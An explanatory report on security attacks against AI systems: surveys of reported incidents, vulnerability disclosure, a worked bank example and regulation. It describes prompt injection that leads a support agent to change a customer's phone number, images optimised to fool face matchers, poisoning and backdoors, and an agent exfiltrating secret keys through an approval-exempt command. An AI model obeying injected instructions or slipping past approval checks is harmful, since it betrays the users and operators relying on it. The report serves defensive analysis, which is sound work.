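Some attacks are more likely to be noticed and reported than others. If a criminal uses an injected deepfake to empty a bank account, the victim complains. But a backdoor in a language model is meant to go unnoticed until someone uses the trigger, and a successful membership inference leaves only a few ordinary queries in the log. The lack of reported cases is therefore fairly good evidence that few people have lost money to adversarial stickers on road signs, but poor evidence that no commercial model contains a backdoor.

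## Surveys and expert workshops

Incident reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. Surveys can also reach organisations that did not disclose attacks, and can cover what they fear and how they protect themselves. But the results depend on who replies and what they count as an attack on AI. In the surveys below, the share reporting such an attack ranges from under 4% of practitioners to over 20% of companies that had suffered a data breach.

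### Two early studies

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. At each, they spoke to a developer who built models and to whoever was responsible for security, who was sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. Most were in the United States or Europe, and none was a start-up.

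Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst called adversarial attacks "futuristic" and worried more about targeted phishing and malware. Because large companies publish the popular machine-learning libraries, many analysts also assumed that these libraries already protected models against manipulation, but error-free code does not make a model robust.

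Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They recruited from their own contacts and from online communities, including one for users of a toolkit for attacking and defending models. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or found it irrelevant to their work. If people who had seen no attacks were more likely to decline, the reported attack rates are too high.

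Twenty-four respondents, or 17.3%, said that someone had circumvented an AI-based system or workflow of theirs. Their descriptions shrink that number considerably:

- Nine gave no usable detail.
- Six described data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning.
- Four described conventional attacks, such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency.
- Five, or 3.6% of the sample, described attacks on machine learning.

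Two of those five were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused deliberately. The other three were job seekers gaming a recruitment system, a vague report of systems retrained to give false outputs, and workers who stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they felt threatened by automation. The last case is the most interesting because the poisoners were insiders who needed no knowledge of machine learning.

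The researchers also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some respondents rated it highly relevant, but the group as a whole rated it below the real attacks. People who knew more about adversarial machine learning worried more about individual attacks, but people who had seen a circumvention were not measurably more worried.

About half the respondents thought an attack was unlikely in the next 12 months, possibly because they were badly informed. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an interview study by Boenisch and colleagues, who found that practitioners had little awareness of the threats because they put functionality before security. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) offers a more charitable explanation, that outsiders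 rarely get access to the models companies use, so there is little to attack. Many of Grosse and colleagues' respondents gave a similar reason for dismissing poisoning and evasion. Both explanations may be partly right, but the second is less convincing now that AI assistants read email from outsiders.

### How many organisations check their AI tools

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% reviewed them only once.

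The increase is too large to be chance, but part of it could come from a change in respondents. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321 qualified respondents, and the later edition had 804 from 92 countries, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. The question also does not specify what an assessment involves, so a company that spends a week testing a new assistant with attacks and one that files the supplier's security certificate can both answer yes.

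The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) used a more representative sample and found a much lower figure. It drew on interviews with 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of those using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices for managing its security risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to do so.

The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the British group includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet. We can roughly correct for this, since the group made up 31% of all businesses and 21% of all businesses had already adopted AI tools. Even if every business with security practices was an adopter, only about 35% of adopters (0.24 × 31 / 21) would have had them, which is still little more than half the World Economic Forum's figure. Most of the remaining gap probably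 reflects company size, since most British businesses are tiny and have no head of information security to answer a global survey.

### How many report an attack

The Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations for IBM's (2026) annual report on the cost of data breaches. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, which is the highest recent figure. The figure was 13% in the previous year's edition (IBM, 2025).

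All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, so the 20% whose breach involved AI is a share of breached organisations, not of all companies. If one company in ten has a breach in a given year, 20% of those would be 2% of all companies. IBM also sells security products, although that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The definition matters even more, because IBM's figure covers breaches of AI systems without showing how often attackers exploited what a model had learned. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). An intruder who copies a model from an open cloud folder, for example, has breached an AI system by conventional means. *Cost of a Data Breach* also classes one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, mostly deepfake impersonation and AI-assisted malware, but the victims may not have used AI at all.

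ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, a conventional security weakness. But only 40% of organisations used such controls, so many without an AI-related breach lacked them too. Victims may also judge their controls more harshly once they know what went wrong.

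The World Economic Forum's most quoted figure on AI weaknesses measures perceptions of risk, not attacks. Its *Outlook* states that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, but the accompanying chart shows whether people thought each risk had increased or decreased. The press release, *New Report*, states that 87% "experienced" rising AI-related vulnerabilities, although respondents could believe the risk was growing without having seen a case.

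Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* notes that 8% of the organisations in IBM's 2025 study were unsure whether someone had compromised their AI. Those that answered no may also be wrong, so part of the rise from 13% to over 20% could come from better detection. Wider use of AI could also explain part of it.

Surveys miss attacks that companies don't notice and count false ones when definitions are loose, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose ten of 1,000 companies suffer an AI-specific attack and half of them notice. If 5% of the other 990 mistake an ordinary intrusion for an attack on AI, about 55 companies will report one, more than five times the true number. Asking for a description of each attack, as Grosse and colleagues did, removes many of the false reports, but the unnoticed attacks remain uncounted.

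### Whether AI flaws fit the ordinary process

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme on technology policy brought together security specialists, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials. They discussed whether the usual process for handling security flaws also works for AI. In that process, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the supplier, the flaw gets a CVE number and a severity score, and the supplier publishes a patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises the views most participants shared. Siva Kumar helped to organise the workshop, so its conclusions aren't fully independent of his interviews.

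The participants saw several ways in which AI flaws differ from ordinary ones:

- A flaw arises from the interaction of the training data and the training algorithm, so developers can hardly predict it before they have trained the model.
- A repair may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, or may be impossible.
- A flaw may exist only briefly, or only in some copies, where a company keeps retraining its model or adapts it separately for many devices.
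- People may disagree about whether something is a flaw at all. Someone who wears sunglasses to avoid face recognition may be attacking the system or just using sunglasses.

They nevertheless opposed a separate system because they considered the existing processes broad enough for many AI flaws. They expected organisations to leave more known flaws unfixed and limit the damage instead. They also wanted a trusted forum where companies could share information about attacks. Several participants from industry and government said that they would benefit from regular exchanges, but that no network for this existed.

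This was an expert judgement, not a test of the process on a sample of flaws. It seems right for product flaws such as EchoLeak, which affected an identifiable Microsoft service and had specific faults that Microsoft could repair. It is less convincing for a sentence that gets a chatbot to break its rules. That sentence may stop working after an unannounced update while a slightly different one still works, so it is unclear what a number would identify or when the flaw would count as fixed.

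### What has changed in numbering and disclosure

Version 4.16 of CWE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), a catalogue of weakness types, includes an entry for prompt injection. A contributor from the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024. CWE lists prompt injection under command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command. This is convenient for anyone searching the catalogue, but it encourages the comparison with SQL injection that David C warned against.

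Numbering individual flaws has taken longer to settle. In early 2025, a working group on AI was still trying to clarify the CVE programme's position for the CVE Board. It later presented a draft playbook that, according to the Board's minutes, covered prompt injection and flaws in which loading a saved model can run an attacker's code. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use AI models rather than in the models themselves. CVE numbers also work best for applications, because an application usually has a supplier, a version and a patch.

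By 2026, the programme's more urgent problem was the number of flaws that people found *with* AI, mostly in ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports analyst Jerry Gamblin's forecast of 70,135 new CVE entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. More than 700 people registered for the CVE Program's July forum on the subject (CVE Program, 2026). Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and invented findings, which overworked volunteers have to check. Gamblin warned against panic, because CVE is a naming system and a longer list doesn't by itself mean more danger. But reports of AI-specific flaws now have to compete with these submissions for the same reviewers.

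The CVE Program also advises people who use AI to find flaws to consider whether a flaw is likely to matter in real installations. It tells them not to assign a CVE number if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in a set-up that is unsupported or of no practical importance.

Disclosure still depends heavily on how the supplier responds, as Cline's long delay showed. Some AI developers now invite attacks through bounty programmes, such as the one Anthropic planned for Opus 5. These programmes can pay for a successful attack even if nobody can patch the flaw, so they suit AI flaws better than a process that ends with a repair.

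### Legal protection for researchers

An invitation can also protect the researcher from prosecution. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits taking information from a computer without authorisation and knowingly sending code or commands that cause unauthorised damage. Musser and colleagues explain that security researchers had long disputed whether the Act covered people who look for flaws in good faith. Many organisations reduced the risk of prosecution by publishing a disclosure programme that authorised outsiders to test their systems.

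The law doesn't fit attacks on AI well. The rule against unauthorised access might not cover a customer who extracts a model through an ordinary account. The rule against damage might, because it defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. But a researcher who makes a chatbot misbehave can't easily predict whether a court would call that an impairment.

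The workshop participants advised against a new offence of "AI hacking". They thought that other laws probably already prohibited malicious attacks, and that a broad new offence could threaten legitimate research. Their advice was sensible in 2022, when courts had decided few relevant cases, but it left researchers dependent on each company's permission. A researcher can sometimes avoid needing permission by attacking a private copy, as Adnan Khan said he did with Cline's project, but researchers have no copy of a hosted commercial model to attack.

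### Reported fears and the incident record

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which single attack would affect it most. The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so at least one count is slightly wrong. The table lists the answers alongside the incidents known by 2026.

| Attack | Organisations that chose it in 2020 | Incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 | The chatbot Tay, and almost nothing else |
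| Model stealing | 6 | Credible accusations by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Reconstruction of training data | 4 | Mainly demonstrations by researchers |
| Backdoor | 4 | No well-documented crime, but hard to notice |
| Membership inference | 3 | None outside research |
| Adversarial examples | 2 | Criminals evade detectors with simple tricks |

Poisoning, the attack that organisations feared most, has one of the smallest numbers of documented cases. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay's fame explains the choice, and one financial company mentioned Tay by name. But the organisations weren't necessarily wrong, because the question was about an attack's effect, not its likelihood. A bank can reasonably fear a poisoned model more than an evaded spam filter, even if poisoning is much rarer.

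A survey with a fixed list can only measure concern about threats its designers have already thought of. The 2020 list did not include prompt injection or agents that attack without instructions.

Fears have since moved towards generative AI. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their main concern about generative AI, up from 22%, while 29% named attackers' growing capabilities, down from 47%. Yet reports of intruders who used AI involve dozens of victims, whereas researchers discovered the best-known leaks through assistants, such as EchoLeak, and these have no confirmed victim. The comparison is a little unfair because the survey's data-leak category also covers employees who paste confidential text into a chatbot, which can do harm without an attacker.

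For most businesses, it is still reasonable to call attacks on models futuristic, as one analyst did. In the British survey, 38% of businesses had experienced phishing in the previous 12 months, and about half of those with any breach or attack had experienced only phishing. Interviewees thought that phishing had become easier for attackers. If AI is part of the reason, many businesses will first encounter AI in attacks against them, whether or not they use a model themselves.

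## Threat models and defences compared with those of conventional attacks

Suppose a bank lets people open accounts online. An applicant photographs a passport and films their own face, and a model compares the two pictures. Existing customers log in with a password and can ask a support agent about their payments. The agent is a language model that can look up transactions and change a customer's contact details. Six attackers try to steal from the bank or its customers:

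1. A thief logs in with a stolen password, which he bought from someone running a fake copy of the bank's website.
2. An intruder types a database command into the application form and copies customer records (SQL injection).
3. A fraudster with a scan of a victim's passport puts on a silicone mask of the victim's face and opens an account in the victim's name.
4. A fraudster with a similar scan sends the bank a face-swapped video through software that poses as the phone's camera (an injected deepfake).
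5. A more technical fraudster, also with a scan, calculates an image that the bank's matcher scores as very similar to the passport photo, even if a person wouldn't see the likeness. He injects the image or holds up a print.
6. A fraudster sends a customer one penny and writes an order to the support agent in the payment reference. When the customer asks about recent payments, the agent reads the order and may replace the customer's phone number with the fraudster's (prompt injection).

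The stolen password and the SQL injection are conventional attacks. The mask, the deepfake and the optimised image are biometric attacks, and the optimised image is also an adversarial example. The prompt injection is AI-specific. The deepfake is also AI-enabled, as is any other attack on the list if the attacker uses an AI system for part of the work.

### The four classes compared

| | Conventional | AI-specific | Biometric | AI-enabled |
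|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Coding error, wrong setting, stolen password or deceived person | What the model has learned, or its lack of a firm boundary between instructions and data | Traits are public, matchers must tolerate variation, and the user controls the phone | Whatever weakness the AI system exploits |
| Access needed | A flaw within reach, a password or a person to deceive | Ordinary use, a text that the model reads, or some of its training data | Ordinary use of the sensor, or control of one's own phone | The same as for the attack that the AI system carries out |
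| Knowledge needed | The flaw, which is often public; none for a bought password | Little for prompt injection; parameters or many queries for an optimised input | A picture of the victim; for injection, how the app receives its pictures | Less than for the same attack by hand |
| Cost of a retry | Low, though failures may raise an alarm | Very low if the attacker can query freely | High for a mask, low for a video | Low |
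| Visibility to the victim | Varies: an injected command is conspicuous, a log-in is not | Low, because a wrong answer looks like an ordinary error | Low, because the log shows a successful match | As for the underlying attack, but volume may give it away |
| Is a fix complete? | Often for coding errors, never for deception | Not for the model, but often for what it can do | Not for fakes; nearly for injection, if the camera signs its pictures | Only if the underlying flaw has a complete fix |
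| How to verify a defence | Inspection of the code, tests, sometimes proof | Adaptive attacks; proofs only for small changes | Error rates on known fakes, or timed attacks by a laboratory | The same tests, at the speed and volume of an AI attacker |
| Recovery | Patch, new passwords, backups | Reverse the model's actions; restrict, retrain or replace the model | Close the false account; a new template is possible, a new face isn't | As for the underlying attack, perhaps on many more systems |

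An AI-enabled attack shares most of its properties with the attack it automates. If an AI agent finds an SQL injection flaw in a bank's application form, the bank still fixes it with a parameterised query. But AI lets the attacker test many more forms with less knowledge.

### What a retry costs

When a defence stops most attempts but not all, the cost of retrying matters as much as the success rate. Suppose each attempt of any kind has an independent 1% chance of success, so an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. Sending 100 penny payments, each with a differently worded prompt injection in its reference, costs £1. Buying 100 masks at £200 each costs £20,000, which is probably more than the fraudster could steal through a new account. A new deepfake costs little more than a new sentence, so the cost of retrying is closer to that of the prompt injection than that of the mask.

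The bank can limit the attempts per passport, but a fraudster can spread his attempts over many victims. With five attempts on each of 1,000 stolen passport scans, he could expect to open about 49 accounts.

Repeating an SQL injection attempt doesn't help against a parameterised query, which resists the millionth attempt as well as the first. An attacker whose AI agents can keep trying indefinitely gains only if the developers left a form without this protection.

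### What the bank can see

The SQL injection may leave its command in the bank's logs, where an analyst can recognise it. The log-in with a stolen password looks like any other, except perhaps for an unfamiliar device. The three face attacks are each recorded as a successful match, and the victims may not learn of the accounts until someone demands payment of a debt.

Face images optimised to fool a matcher are also hard to detect. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly. A bank that can't get a robust matcher therefore shouldn't expect to buy a reliable detector for these images.

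David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to defend against prompt injection. An attacker will probably have to refine the attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. A sudden series of refused requests to change phone numbers would be a useful warning for the bank.

A successful change is harder to notice, because the log attributes it to the bank's own agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that such records look legitimate and delay detection. The bank should therefore also record which texts the agent read before it made each change.

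### Fixing a flaw and checking the fix

SQL injection is the best case for a defender. The bank's developers can find every place where a program sends text to the database and use a parameterised query there, and an inspector can confirm the repair from the code. Even so, the fix spread slowly. David C writes that the attack is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010, and became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

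Nobody can inspect a face matcher in the same way. The bank can ask a laboratory to count the masks that its detector misses, or to spend several weeks looking for a working injection, but neither test covers fakes that nobody tried. Vassilev and colleagues write that many defences against AI-specific attacks are based on experiments and lack provable guarantees. They add that developers in fields such as avionics and cryptography can verify software mathematically, but this costs so much that they mainly do it where regulators require it. Extending these methods to large models needs more research, and most of the bank's ordinary software has no such proof either.

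Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that can trigger it. The support agent could therefore pass a long test and still obey an instruction in a payment reference that no tester thought of. They still consider testing useful, because it can make a successful attack take more effort than an attacker is willing to put in.

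The bank can, however, inspect the program around the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a reference monitor, a component that checks every request from the model against a written policy and that the model can't bypass. If the policy only lets the agent read the current customer's transactions, an inspector can confirm that no text in a payment reference will make the agent change a phone number, without assuming anything about the model. But if the policy permits changes to contact details, it also permits the fraudster's change, unless it requires the customer to confirm.

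### Recovery

A bank can replace a stolen password. After an SQL injection, developers may repair the exploited form the same day, but they can't recall the copied records. If fraudsters open accounts with stolen passport scans, the bank can close the accounts and watch for the passport details, but the fraudsters can try another bank with the same scans.

After the prompt injection, the bank restores the customer's phone number and deletes the payment reference, but the fraudster can send another penny with a differently worded reference. The quickest effective response is therefore to remove the agent's permission to change contact details. Customers would have to change their details themselves or call a member of staff, which is a small loss of service.

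### Which control stops which attack

In the table below, "stops" means the attack as described fails no matter how often the attacker repeats it, if the control works as designed. "Reduces" means the attack fails more often, and "limits" means it may still succeed but does less damage. A dash means little or no effect.

| Control | Stolen password | SQL injection | Mask | Injected deepfake | Optimised image | Prompt injection |
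|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey at log-in | Stops | – | – | – | – | – |
| Customer confirms new contact details on a registered phone | Limits | – | – | – | – | Stops, unless the customer confirms by mistake |
| Parameterised queries | – | Stops | – | – | – | – |
| Check of the passport's chip | – | – | Stops | Stops | Stops | – |
| Presentation attack detection | – | – | Reduces | – | Reduces, if printed | – |
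| Signed capture | – | – | – | Stops | Stops, if injected | – |
| Deepfake detection | – | – | – | Reduces | May reduce | – |
| Adversarial training of the matcher | – | – | – | – | Reduces | – |
| Training the agent to ignore orders in data | – | – | – | – | – | Reduces |
| Reference monitor for the agent | – | – | – | – | – | Stops forbidden actions |
| Low payment limits for new accounts and after changes | Limits | – | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |

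A passkey is a cryptographic key on the customer's device that works only with the bank's real website, so a fake page can't collect it. It doesn't help against the face attacks here because the fraudsters are opening new accounts, for which the bank has no device on record. For an existing customer, requiring both the passkey and a face check would stop a fraudster who had only a mask.

Checking the passport chip stops all three face attacks because the fraudsters have only scans of the passport, not the chip. The chip holds data that the issuing country has signed, and the bank's app can check the signature and, with many passports, whether the chip is a copy. Someone who steals the passport itself can pass this check, and the bank then depends on its face matcher and detectors. The bank also needs another procedure for applicants whose phone or passport doesn't support the check, and fraudsters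 will choose that one.

Controls inside a model only reduce attacks. The controls that stop an attack outright are all ordinary security engineering, and most would work the same way if the matcher and the agent were conventional programs. But they stop only what the bank can express as a firm rule, and a rule about permissions cannot make the agent summarise a customer's payments accurately.

AI systems can also be compromised through ordinary failures of access control. ASD's ACSC describes an organisation with a support agent much like the bank's. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier, gives it broad access and checks permissions only when the system starts. An attacker who takes over this component can use the agent's old permissions to reach account functions, then move on to other agents that handle billing and refunds. The organisation should have checked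 each request when the agent made it, a principle called complete mediation. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the rules that agents should inherit from traditional security, because agents combine language models with ordinary software.

### The dispute over whether AI attacks are a new kind

Comiter calls attacks on AI "fundamentally different" from traditional cyberattacks. He argues that conventional vulnerabilities generally come from programmer or user mistakes that can be identified and corrected, whereas attacks on AI exploit the algorithms themselves and their reliance on data. An attacker may therefore succeed even if the developer trained the model perfectly on clean data. These attacks also don't require hacking the target, and some don't even require a computer. For example, a fraudster can use an optimised print against a bank without breaking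 into its systems.

A government agency that finds an ordinary software flaw has to choose between reporting it, so that the supplier can repair it, and keeping it for its own use. Such flaws are usually unknown until someone finds them, and then easy to fix. Comiter argues that AI flaws are already known but have no known remedy, so the hard question is whether to publish a defence when oppressive governments could use it too.

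But Comiter concedes that the two kinds of attack are linked, and that strong conventional defences make some attacks on AI harder. Attackers often need a dataset or details of the model, and in many cases they would get these through a conventional intrusion. If the bank's intruder also copied the matcher's parameters, he could sell them to the fraudster with the optimised image, who would then have white-box knowledge.

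ASD's ACSC and its partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom take the opposing view. They write that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, use networks and face many of the same threats. In their view, organisations should therefore handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline. One partner, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had already applied this argument to testing. In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA accepts that AI requires some adaptation but finds no difference "so large as to warrant a drastically different approach". It notes that ordinary programs can be unpredictable too, for instance when the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

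*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this view with eleven attacks on real agents. In all eleven, sensitive information could flow somewhere it shouldn't have gone. In at least six, the agent also had more permissions than its task required. In one case, the attacker hid an instruction in a code file, and Anthropic's Claude Code read secret keys and sent them out using ping, a simple network command. Claude Code required the user's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but mistakenly exempted ping. The prompt injection was AI-specific, but Anthropic could close the gap by changing the list of commands exempt from approval.

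These cases are good evidence that ordinary controls could have prevented much of the damage. They don't show how often such controls would stop an attacker who had prepared for them, since the researchers chose the cases and analysed them afterwards. The cases also concern agents, which do harm largely through actions that a program can block. A face matcher does harm by giving a wrong answer, which a reference monitor can't detect.

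Another objection to Comiter is that conventional security has permanent weaknesses too. He lists user education among conventional remedies, but training staff and customers only makes phishing less successful. Hardware side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing, are also hard to remove. Spectre, a group of such flaws disclosed in 2018, arises from the way processors predict what a program will do next. Chip makers and software developers have made these flaws harder to exploit, sometimes with changes that slow computers down, but processors still rely on this kind of prediction.

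A defence against prompt injection can be worth having even if it sometimes fails, and the same is true of conventional defences. For example, many systems don't let a program both write to a region of memory and run code from it, which stops an attacker from inserting new code there and running it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that attackers can get around this by reusing code that is already present, but still describes the protection as foundational.

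Comiter's contrast also depends on a narrow idea of a conventional vulnerability. Musser and colleagues define vulnerabilities more broadly, to include design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as well as coding errors. They found important practical differences between flaws in deep-learning models and other vulnerabilities, but they explicitly deny that the two differ in kind.

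On the opposing side, ASD's ACSC and its partners also concede that agents are harder to secure than traditional digital systems. In 2023, CISA wrote that "AI is software", but also that inputs that force a misclassification differ in practice from those that ordinary validation handles. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where David C works, co-wrote the 2026 guidance only months after he had warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. The two positions are compatible, because an organisation can manage a flaw through its usual process without expecting to fix it completely.

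The usual security principles also need adapting for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with Android apps, whose developers can choose permissions in advance because an app does a fixed set of tasks. A general agent receives its task in everyday language, and the task may change along the way. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* adds that the user who sets the task may know nothing about security. The bank's problem is easier because its agent has only a few narrow tasks and its own developers can write the policy.

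For the model itself, Comiter is right about three rows of the comparison table: the root cause, the completeness of a fix and the verification of a defence. The bank can repair its application form and inspect the repair, but it can't do the same for its matcher. He is wrong to extend the contrast to all conventional attacks, because phishing has no complete fix either.

The opposing side is right about access, knowledge and most of recovery. Neither the penny payment nor the fake website that collected the password required an intrusion. Stolen model files make it easier to produce an optimised image. Closing a false account or restoring a phone number is ordinary incident response. The exception is the victim's face, which cannot be replaced, but that would be a problem even if the matcher used hand-written rules. The column on AI-enabled attacks also supports this side wherever the AI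 system exploits a conventional weakness.

The effort needed to retry an attack and the attack's visibility vary more within the classes than between them, so they support neither side. A mask and an injected deepfake are both biometric attacks, but they take very different amounts of effort to retry. Using a stolen password is a conventional attack, and it may be as hard to notice as a prompt injection.

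The bank therefore needs to budget for flaws that remain unfixed, test its models repeatedly, and keep an agent away from any task where the remaining risk would be unacceptable. It doesn't need a separate security department for AI to do this.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a single security duty that includes an AI-specific part. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The law firm Lewis Silkin says they must resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

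The article then lists AI-specific threats: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers need measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. This wording allows for cases where a provider can't prevent or repair the problem. The list doesn't include prompt injection or masks, but prompt injection could count as an input designed to make the model err, and the general duty could cover both.

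The measures must suit the circumstances and risks, but the article doesn't specify, for example, how many optimised images a bank's matcher may accept. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those used in machine-learning research. They hope their analysis will inform the technical standards and measurement methods that are supposed to supply the detail.

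These duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services;
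- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

The bank's duty depends on what each system does, not on how an attacker might fool it. The National Law Review lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, so a model that decides on loans probably has to comply from December 2027. Biometrics is also a listed field, but that doesn't settle whether comparing one applicant with one passport photo counts, so the bank would need legal advice on its face check. A support agent that only answers questions about payments may fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it is the easiest of the three to attack with a sentence.

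### The ETSI baseline

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a technical specification for AI security, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI (2025) described it as having 13 principles and 72 trackable requirements, covering a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI adopted its successor, EN 304 223, as a full European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards.

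This successor, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, as ASD's ACSC and its partners do. But its introduction justifies a special standard by citing "distinct differences" from traditional software, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

Several of the standard's requirements allow for flaws that nobody can repair. Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they can't. If the supplier of the bank's language model can't resolve a threat such as prompt injection, it must inform the bank, which must then inform its customers. A supplier of conventional software may also have to disclose an unfixed flaw, but usually expects to fix it later. The standard states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

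Other requirements would be familiar to any security team. The bank must give its agent only the permissions it needs, keep logs of system and user actions, and have a tested recovery plan. It should also be able to restore a known good state, so it needs to keep an earlier version of the model in case the current one is poisoned. Developers must record where they got public training data, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. After a major update, they should test the system as though it were a new model.

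The ETSI standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so two banks could both follow it even if one bank's agent obeyed ten times as many injected instructions as the other's. The standard is useful as a checklist of responsibilities, but buyers still need test results to compare products.

### NIST's rules for identity and AI

NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, apply to the online services of US federal agencies. Because a face isn't secret, the guidelines require anyone who logs in with a biometric trait to also use a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone. This rule can't help when someone opens a first account, so the guidelines also include controls against injected and forged media in remote identity checks.

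NIST is extending its general security documents to AI systems. The newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) reported a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft has separate parts on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks.

In August 2025, NIST also proposed "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its existing catalogue for particular uses of AI, including generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The bank could apply the single-agent overlay to its support agent and the ordinary catalogue to the database behind it.
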